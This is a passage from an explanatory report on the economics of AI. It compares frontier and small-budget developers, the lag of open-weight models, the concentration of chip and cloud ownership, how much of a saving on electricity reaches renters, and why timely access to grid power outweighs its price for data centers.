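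Fogelson and colleagues apply this contrast to data from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The paper uses METR's earlier estimate that the length of task a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months. Both developers start at the same level when GPT-4 is released in March 2023. With slightly updated growth rates, the developer on a fixed budget then follows the same path at 55% of the leader's speed. The table is calculated from the paper's equations.

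| Years after GPT-4 | Task length at 50% success, leader | Task length at 50% success, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51.3% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 95.8% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97.4% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap between the two developers' models rises from 22 percentage points to more than 26, then falls below 3. The gap in the length of tasks they can do keeps growing. After ten years, the leader's model can do tasks that would take a person about seven years, while the other developer's model can do only those that would take less than two working weeks. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and assume that the trend continues unchanged.

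A developer on a small budget could do well in markets where customers need a fixed job done, such as reading invoices or answering routine questions. Chess is an extreme case. A program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so more compute doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people, although it still helps one program beat another.

### When only the best model wins

A government contract may go to whichever model scores highest, even if the runner-up is only a tenth of a point behind. Fogelson and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover rewards like this, because they depend on every competitor's score. The leader could win every contract even if the gap in scores is closing.

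Pilz and colleagues expect this in financial trading, where a tiny speed advantage can decide who profits, in lawsuits, and in entertainment, where companies compete for limited attention. Chance makes such contests less one-sided. When luck plays a part in each contest, the weaker of two almost equally good models wins almost half the time.

Leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage. Google, for example, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching less convenient. Smaller developers have responded by specializing. Pilz and colleagues mention models for finance, programming and role-playing that beat GPT-4 in their own fields but fall well short of it on general tests.

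### Secret methods

In the calculations so far, every developer benefits equally from better algorithms. In practice, the leaders publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than their cloud customers do.

Secrecy matters far more than the price of power. Suppose secrecy limits the small developer's gains from better algorithms to 1.67-fold a year, the square root of 2.8, while the leader still gains 2.8-fold. In the loss formula, the gap would then peak at 0.34 after about four years instead of 0.20 after 3.3, and after ten years it would be 0.21 instead of 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap still closes eventually on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress reaches everyone, but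 a small developer might have to wait a very long time.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, accounting for training compute, release date and developer. All ten major developers they examined got more performance from a given amount of compute than small developers did. They estimate that a small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek to match its performance, and 60 times as much as Microsoft to match Microsoft's.

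These advantages include better data and the use of larger models as teachers, as well as secret algorithms. But Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between the top models at the start and end of their sample. Methods mattered much more for smaller models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. A small developer with good methods therefore has a better chance of building an efficient mid-range model than of matching the leaders. The sample ends before most of today's reasoning models came out, so the balance may have changed.

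### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models offer the best measurements of how quickly others follow the leaders, since anyone can test them. The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find out when a closed model first reached it. The results depend on the test:

- On a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of December 3, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.
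- On its own general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months.
- On cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. That was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026.
- On understanding photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
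- *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those that keep their questions private.

The last result suggests that the general indexes may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model then scores better on the test than on similar work.

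The UK government's AI Security Institute tested cybersecurity skills separately. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind the frontier on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

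A larger lag on long tasks doesn't really test the theory, though it seems to fit the contrast between measures with and without a ceiling. In Fogelson and colleagues' calculations, every score depends only on effective compute, so a developer on a fixed budget is equally far behind in time on every measure. Something else must explain why the lag varies, such as which skills developers choose to train. AISI also treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

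A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release. But in a test by the British and American governments, it scored 32.2% while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

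All these lags measure how long ago the leaders were at a follower's current level. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the time the follower will need to reach today's best can be different. A developer whose model is three months behind could need six months to get there if it improves half as fast as the leaders did. The measurements also count only models that the public can use, so they leave out anything the leaders have built but not released.

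The May estimate may already be out of date because the leading models have since improved. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, compared with about 159 for the best closed models in the May data.

### Who trains the models that catch up?

The leading open-weight models in these measurements came from Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta and Amazon, and none came from a university or a small firm. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open-weight models people discuss today come from China, whereas earlier ones were almost always Meta's.

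The Chinese companies have much less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But the Chinese companies can still pay for many large experiments, and they spend more on these than on their final training runs.

Those final runs can be small. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a ninetieth of the estimate for Grok 4, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. At Grok 4's cost per operation, Kimi K2.5's run would have cost about $6 million.

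Kimi K2.5 was closer to the leading models than the growth rates used by Fogelson and colleagues would imply. At those rates, a developer that had kept spending what GPT-4 cost would have been 1.3 years behind by January 2026. Kimi K2.5 used less compute than GPT-4, but it reached a score that GPT-5 had passed less than six months earlier. Kimi's developer must have had some source of progress besides cheaper chips and the usual improvement in algorithms.

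*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways that developers with less money might catch up. The first is better research. A shortage of compute may push a company to find efficient methods, but richer rivals can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, so Epoch AI sees no overall advantage for the poorer company.

Developers on small budgets might also catch up by copying the leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models.

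Epoch AI finds that the most convincing explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. Distillation works less well for very small models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

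Distillation is also affordable for small developers. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens of R1's output are enough. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes roughly 8 × 10^20 operations (six per parameter and token), which would cost less than $1,000 at Grok 4's cost per operation. A small team would probably pay more because it would use its chips less efficiently, but a university could easily afford it. The low cost depends on others having already released two much more expensive models, R1 (the teacher) and one of Alibaba's Qwen models (the starting point).

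Small developers have had some success with training from scratch. Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. However, its developers also used distillation, and it competed with models of its own size, not with the leaders' models.

Nearly all the measured catching up therefore comes from companies with large budgets that chose to publish their models. Small developers adapt those models for particular uses, but they can't always run them. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Storing them at 4 bits each takes 1.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of 18 H100 chips. At the second-hand price of $18,500 each, the chips would cost about $330,000.

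Smaller open-weight models are more accessible. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. But small developers can't ensure that companies keep releasing such models. Meta's chief executive wrote in July 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving toward closed releases, while Baidu moved toward open ones after DeepSeek published R1. If the main publishers stopped releasing open-weight models, small developers could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, but for anything better they would have to pay for access to closed models or train their own.

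## Do the owners of chips and clouds pass savings on?

For most of 2026, customers wanted more computing than the owners of AI chips could supply. In such a market, rent depends on what customers will pay, so a smaller electricity bill only adds to the owners' profit. When owners have to compete for customers, most of the saving reaches renters, but halving the price of electricity would save them only about 5 cents per chip-hour. Most small actors rent their computing, so what they pay depends far more on how hard the owners compete than on the owners' electricity bills.

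### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts them to equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's seventh-generation chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

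Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains where the numbers come from. The group estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have delivered, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The data have several weaknesses:

- They count a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before the chip starts work in a data center.
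- They leave out chips that smugglers have brought into China. These belong to other owners, so the true share of the five hyperscalers may be a little below 71%.
- They treat some data centers as one company's property although outside investors own part of them.
- A significant minority of chips belongs to "Other" owners that Epoch AI can't break down further.

Owners outside the big five at least doubled their computing power in 2025 if their share of the world total at the end of 2024 was between 29% and 37%, though the hyperscalers still pulled further ahead. These smaller owners held roughly 5.8 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The world total tripled that year, so at those shares they would have held 1.9 to 2.5 million at the end of 2024.

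### Owning chips and using them

Some of the largest users of AI chips own almost none. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing power that five frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models) used at the end of 2025. The estimates include research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Whose chips |
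| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

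Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million chips. Nobody knows how many of the 20 million chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two, so the five developers would have used between 38% and 51% of the running chips. The rest run other companies' language models, open-weight models, and systems unrelated to chatbots. Meta, for instance, uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

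The use of computing power may become concentrated faster than its ownership. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and growth at that pace would soon require more investment than the economy could support unless it grew much faster.

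Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data center in Memphis and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that rents this much is in a very different position from a startup that pays for computing by credit card. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of this year's shortage.

### Cloud market shares

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell most of the world's cloud computing, but their combined share fell in the latest quarter. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, tracks what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure, meaning rented servers, storage and the software platforms that run on them. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the top three's share of this spending at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. The table adds Synergy's later figures, the last of which comes from Haranas's *Cloud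 Market Share Q3* (2026).

| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Top three | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% | $107 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% | $119 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% | $143 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% | $168 billion |

(The shares for Q3 2025 add up to 62% because of rounding.)

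The top three providers had 63% of the whole cloud infrastructure market in both Q4 2025 and Q2 2026, though press reports often give 67% or 68%. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* reported 68% of all spending on cloud infrastructure, but the original announcement, Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, gives 68% as their share of the public cloud only. That excludes hosted private clouds, where a provider runs equipment for a single customer and the top three are weaker. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* probably contains the same mistake, since it gives a combined share of 67% but individual shares that add up to 63%.

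The public-cloud figure was higher in the third quarter of 2022, at 72% according to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy*, though Synergy may have changed its definitions since.

Cloud revenue is a poor guide to who controls AI computing. It includes revenue from hosting ordinary websites and databases, and it leaves out the computing that Google and Meta run for themselves. Meta has no cloud division but owns about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Companies can also earn cloud revenue from chips they rent. Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten this autumn with 2% of the market, but it rents nearly all of its chips, largely from Amazon and Google.

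Still, the latest figures suggest that the leaders are not steadily taking over. Spending with companies outside the top three rose about 65% in a year, from about $40 billion to $66 billion, while spending with the top three rose roughly 50%.

### Do neoclouds make the market less concentrated?

Part of that growth went to neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* reports that revenue from renting out AI chips was growing by more than 200% a year across the industry in late 2025. ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects neoclouds to have 20% of a $267 billion market for AI cloud services by 2030.

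Neoclouds increase the number of companies that own chips, but much of their capacity goes to customers that are already very large. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda this year. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. A university can't rent chips in a new data center if the owner has promised them all to Anthropic.

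Large contracts help a neocloud borrow, since banks lend more readily against five years of guaranteed rent, but they also make it dependent on one or two customers. According to Gibson, neoclouds are spending cash much faster than they earn it. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about the size of their debts. In the Japanese trade press, クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) cites a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will struggle to stay independent. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, also expects consolidation. If a hyperscaler bought a failing neocloud, it would get the chips and probably the grid connection.

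Nvidia has a reason to keep these companies in business, because without them it would depend more on a few hyperscalers, several of which design rival chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* that Nvidia began offering AI clouds revenue sharing and credit support in July. This gave startups that could not have paid in advance access to its chips, but they now depend on Nvidia for financing as well as hardware.

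### How much of a saving reaches customers

Pass-through is the part of a seller's cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. Economic theory gives three simple cases.

Under strong competition, the price equals the full cost of supplying one more unit. If every seller's cost falls by 5 cents, any seller that keeps its old price loses its customers to the others, so the price falls by the whole 5 cents.

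A monopolist chooses its own price. Suppose demand follows a straight line, so that selling Q units requires a price of a − bQ, and each unit costs c. The monopolist's profit is (a − bQ − c) × Q, which is highest when Q = (a − c) / 2b. Putting this quantity back into the demand line gives the price:

*price = (a + c) / 2*

If the cost c falls by 5 cents, the monopolist's price falls by 2.5 cents. It cuts the price only because the lower cost makes it profitable to sell a little more. The pass-through is one-half because demand is a straight line, and with some other demand curves a monopolist would pass on more. If n equal firms face straight-line demand and compete by choosing how much to supply, the pass-through is n / (n + 1), or three-quarters for three firms.

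When owners have no spare capacity, cost drops out. They can rent out only K units, and the price that makes demand equal to K is:

*price = a − bK*

The cost c doesn't appear in this formula, so the pass-through is zero until someone adds capacity. Cheaper electricity gives owners no extra chips to rent, and a seller that cut its price would only have to turn away more customers.

The market rate for renting an H100 was $3.28 an hour on September 7. Halving an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kWh would save the chip's owner 5.25 cents an hour. The table shows how this would affect a startup that rents 100 H100s all year for about $2.9 million.

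| Market | Pass-through | New rent per hour | Startup's yearly saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong competition | 100% | $3.23 | $46,000 |
| Monopolist with straight-line demand | 50% | $3.25 | $23,000 |
| No spare capacity | 0% | $3.28 | $0 |

The best case saves the startup 1.6% of its bill.

All three cases assume that power gets cheaper for every seller. Customers save even less when it gets cheaper at only one site. If one neocloud signs an unusually good power contract in a competitive market, the rent it can charge still depends on what other sellers pay for power, so it keeps nearly all of the savings.

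Model developers can also keep savings that chip owners pass on. Anthropic, for example, rents chips and sells tokens to customers. If the chip owner and the model developer were both monopolists and demand for tokens were linear, each would pass on half of the saving that reached it, and the customer would get a quarter of the original saving. Under a five-year contract with a fixed rent, the chip owner keeps the saving until the contract expires.

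Chipmakers can keep some of the savings from a more efficient chip by charging more for it. If a new chip did an H100's work with half the electricity, its owner would save about $460 a year, or $2,300 over five years. Nvidia could charge nearly that much more for the chip and still find buyers.

Better software, by contrast, can lower token prices even in a shortage, because it produces more tokens from the same chips. In the last formula, it raises K. If every seller doubled its output of tokens and the price elasticity of demand was 1.1, the price would have to fall by 47% for sellers to sell them all, whether or not they wanted to pass on savings. This is one reason token prices could fall this year while the rent for a chip rose.

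### What rents did in 2026

Chip rents in 2026 rose far more than electricity costs can explain. Last winter, the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 65 cents, about six times the chip's entire hourly electricity cost. The past year's rise in US electricity prices added less than a cent to the hourly cost of running an H100. Rents were still rising in the autumn. Nebius, a large neocloud, raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on October 1, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

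New servers also became more expensive, but that didn't change what owners had already paid for their H100s. They raised the rent because customers would pay it. In October, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) described bitter rivals forming alliances and executives stepping in personally to get computing power. This is close to the case with no spare capacity, so if electricity had become cheaper in those months, customers would probably have received none of the saving.

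The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that a sudden excess of supply developed in the weeks leading up to late November. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds that brokers had noticed AI startups quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had committed to. It is too early to tell whether this will last, but nothing in the power market explains it.

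Owners would pass on more of their savings during a long glut of chips, because those with idle chips would undercut each other until rents approached running costs. Cheaper electricity would then lower rents directly, as it already can for the V100.

The length of the contract also matters more than the power price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compare what customers pay for a megawatt of AI computing for a year:

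| Length of commitment | Yearly price per megawatt |
| --- | --- |
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | Over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Spread over five years, the cost of building is $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year. The comparison is rough, since companies measure megawatts differently and some of the long contracts may date from before the shortage. But the gap is far larger than the cost of electricity, which is about $0.6 million per megawatt a year in Epoch AI's data center model. A startup that can't commit to five years may be charged two to four times as much as a company that can, while halving the price of electricity would save less than 1% of the short-term rate.

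### Why size lowers costs

Large owners have several advantages that don't depend on cheap power, the first being a lower cost of capital. Suppose a hyperscaler raises money at 7% a year and a neocloud at 12%. Over five years, $1 billion worth of servers costs the hyperscaler $244 million a year and the neocloud $277 million, or 14% more. Because servers account for most of the cost of a data center, the neocloud's total cost is at least 7% higher. Halving its electricity price would offset no more than half of that difference.

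In a shortage, even a buyer with money may have to wait for chips, and a chipmaker has good reason to first serve customers that order years ahead and in very large numbers. The hyperscalers can also avoid some of Nvidia's profit margin by designing their own chips. The possible saving is large, because the H100's list price was about six times its manufacturing cost. But design also requires paying engineers and outside partners, and only a company that needs a great many chips can spread that cost over enough of them to make it worthwhile. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic.

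An owner whose chips are in use half the time pays 60% more per hour of work than one whose chips are in use 80% of the time. To keep its chips busy when demand changes, Google can move them between research, its own products and cloud customers, which a neocloud with a single large tenant can't do.

Data and customer relationships help companies keep the customers that low costs attract. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that large technology companies control computing infrastructure, training data, models and the channels through which AI products reach users. He believes this gives them "both the means and motivation" to hold back rivals. A hospital that keeps its records in Microsoft's cloud, for example, will find it easiest to use the models Microsoft offers there. Corrigan's argument covers what incumbents are able to do, but not how much they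 have raised prices.

In July 2025, after a long market investigation into cloud services, an inquiry group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns above their cost of capital for years, and few customers switched provider. The group blamed technical differences between clouds, the fees that providers charge for moving data out, and the terms on which Microsoft licenses its software for use on rival clouds. It recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the authority set rules for each company. The years of high returns suggest that customers were not getting every saving, although the investigation covered much more than AI chips.

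### Evidence of competition

Amazon has most of these advantages, yet its share of cloud spending fell from just over 32% in 2021 to 26% in the third quarter of 2026. Until 2025 Microsoft and Google took most of what it lost, which left the top three as strong as before. In the past year newcomers have gained too. SpaceX, which took over xAI's data centers, already has 3% of the market. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), which covers Synergy's latest data, reports that the rapid growth of neoclouds is weakening older providers.

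Large sellers also cut prices when competition forces them to. In June 2025, Amazon lowered the on-demand price of its H100 servers by more than 40%, a cut many times larger than the cost of the chips' electricity. Competition may also have contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discounts. It is strongest in hosting open-weight models, where dozens of providers sell nearly the same product and customers can switch in an afternoon. It is weaker where customers need thousands of connected chips, which few companies can supply.

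Newcomers may have trouble keeping prices low. Dinsdale expects many of them to find profitability "a huge challenge". When a company rents out chips below their full cost, its investors are subsidizing customers, on top of any savings the company passes on. That subsidy lasts only as long as the investors are willing to pay for it.

### Did efficiency make ownership more concentrated?

Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, chips became much more efficient and the five hyperscalers' share of AI computing power rose by eight percentage points, but this does not show that one caused the other. Hyperscalers were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year because they expected demand for AI to grow and had the profits to pay for it. They might have bought just as many chips if efficiency had not improved. Concentration may also have contributed to the efficiency gains, since the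 largest companies design efficient chips and buildings that smaller ones can't afford to develop.

The timing doesn't settle whether better chips changed the top three clouds' market share. Chips have improved at a fairly steady rate for a decade, while that share rose by two percentage points in two years and then fell by two within a year. Cheaper electricity is an even less likely cause of these shifts, because US power became more expensive.

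Cheaper power would directly change who owns computing capacity very little. Halving the electricity price would save the owner of a one-gigawatt data center about $295 million a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says building a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, so an owner that spent the entire saving on expansion could add 0.6% to its capacity each year. If only the five hyperscalers got the cheaper power, a year of such spending would raise their share of capacity from 71.0% to 71.1%.

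## Does access to power matter more than its price?

For the owner of a large data center, getting power soon matters far more than getting it cheaply. The owner of a finished one-gigawatt site loses more from a month without electricity than from paying double for power for a year. Large companies therefore build or finance their own power plants, which few small operators can afford. But small operators need much smaller connections, and most rent chips from a company that already has power.

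### What it takes to get connected

Customers pay for electricity by the megawatt-hour. A grid connection lets a customer draw up to a certain number of megawatts at any moment, and it requires lines and transformers that can carry that much power. A region can have cheap electricity but no grid capacity for a new data center, for instance because the cheap power plants are on the far side of an overloaded line.

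Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes how a large project connects to the grid. Engineers first simulate how power would flow at peak demand. If a line or transformer would overload, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost, and the applicant either pays or withdraws. If an applicant withdraws, engineers may have to redo later applicants' studies that were based on the upgrade being built. Applying costs little and grid operators process requests in the order they arrive, so developers also submit speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places.

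In October 2025, data centers were queuing for 143.5 GW on the main Texas grid, where total demand has never exceeded 85.9 GW. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, found that Texas had approved little more than 1 GW of such requests in the previous twelve months. Many requests will come to nothing. In mid-2024, one Ohio utility had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from developers who didn't control any land for the project.

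An approved project still needs equipment. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that gas turbines and the transformers that connect generators to the grid take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. It also reports that a utility may promise 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029, often without penalty. The customer may have to put down a large deposit, provide a bank guarantee or promise to pay for power it doesn't use. In 2026, the data center company Switch arranged a multi-billion-dollar guarantee facility for such obligations.

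Rabobank estimates that connecting to the US grid takes three to seven years, while building a data center takes only one to two. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection can reach seven years, according to Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*.

### What a month of delay costs

In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center, electricity makes up $0.59 billion of the $8.5 billion yearly cost, so doubling its price adds $0.59 billion a year. If the site is complete but has no power, the owner saves the electricity but still bears the other $7.91 billion. Each idle month therefore wastes:

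*$7.91 billion / 12 ≈ $0.66 billion*

That would cover the extra cost of double-priced electricity for 13 months.

This calculation assumes that the chips are already in the building. An owner who expects the delay can order them later and lose only the profit the site would have made, but if the chips are already waiting, the owner loses the revenue they would have earned, which should be more than they cost. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. The table combines this estimate with Epoch AI's costs.

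| What the owner loses | Cost of one month's delay | Months for which it would cover the extra cost of double-priced power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cost of idle equipment | $0.66 billion | 13 |
| Revenue from equipment already bought, less unused electricity | $0.78–0.95 billion | 16–19 |
| Profit only, because the owner postponed all spending | $0.13–0.29 billion | 2.5–6 |

Faster access to power is worth more than a low price in every case. The revenue estimate dates from December 2025, before this year's rise in chip rents, so the loss is probably larger now.

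Early power is therefore worth buying even at a very high price. The site in the model uses about 7.1 TWh a year. If it earns just enough to cover its usual costs of $8.5 billion, running it is better than leaving it idle as long as electricity costs less than $1.20 per kWh, 14 times the model's price.

Building a power plant on site costs much less than that. Pandey and colleagues put suitable gas turbines and engines at about $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed. The plant needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and in their examples a 200 MW data center has 270 or 286 MW of generators. With cooling, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment draws 1.14 GW, so at the same ratios it would need about 1.5 to 1.6 GW of generators. These would cost $2.6 billion to $3.3 billion before fuel and maintenance, about as much as four or five idle months.

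On-site power usually costs more than grid power, mainly because it needs spare machines, whereas the grid's thousands of generators back each other up. The US grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. Some AI companies now accept lower availability. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators and aim for only 99% availability, which allows more than three days of outages a year.

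### How large companies get power sooner

AI companies are paying a premium for off-grid power in order to save time, as the economist Meredith Fowlie describes in *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026). She cites a count by the data firm Cleanview of about 2 GW of off-grid generation already powering US data centers and another 90 GW that companies have announced or planned. Some projects are running, but the largest are still years from completion:

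- In Memphis, xAI's first data center could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site, which it intended to keep as backup once the grid could supply the rest.
- In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe installed 360 MW of turbines at a campus for OpenAI and Oracle that should eventually reach 1.2 GW and draw power from the grid as well. About 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.
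- Amazon has a 20-year contract for a 1,200 MW data center beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, which will reach full capacity by 2032. Because the plant already supplied the grid, state regulators can require the data center to cut its demand in an emergency.
- Amazon is also developing a 7.6 GW off-grid data center in West Texas that would run on gas, and Microsoft is developing one of about 2 GW nearby with the oil company Chevron. Both were still in development in September 2026, according to Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*.

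Large companies also sign long contracts with plants elsewhere. Technology companies accounted for about 40% of the renewable power that corporations contracted for in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data center operators' conditional agreements to buy from small nuclear reactors rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in 2026, though most of those reactors don't exist yet. Such contracts help developers finance new plants, but they don't get a data center connected any sooner. A company can also buy a developer. In December 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which builds power plants and data centers together.

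Not all of the announced 90 GW will be built. The IEA tracks on-site gas projects by satellite and finds many still at an early stage. Demand from AI data centers can change sharply within moments, and gas plants struggle to keep up without batteries. On-site gas also pollutes the surrounding area. Ostrovsky cites an analysis which found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines.

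### Can small operators do the same?

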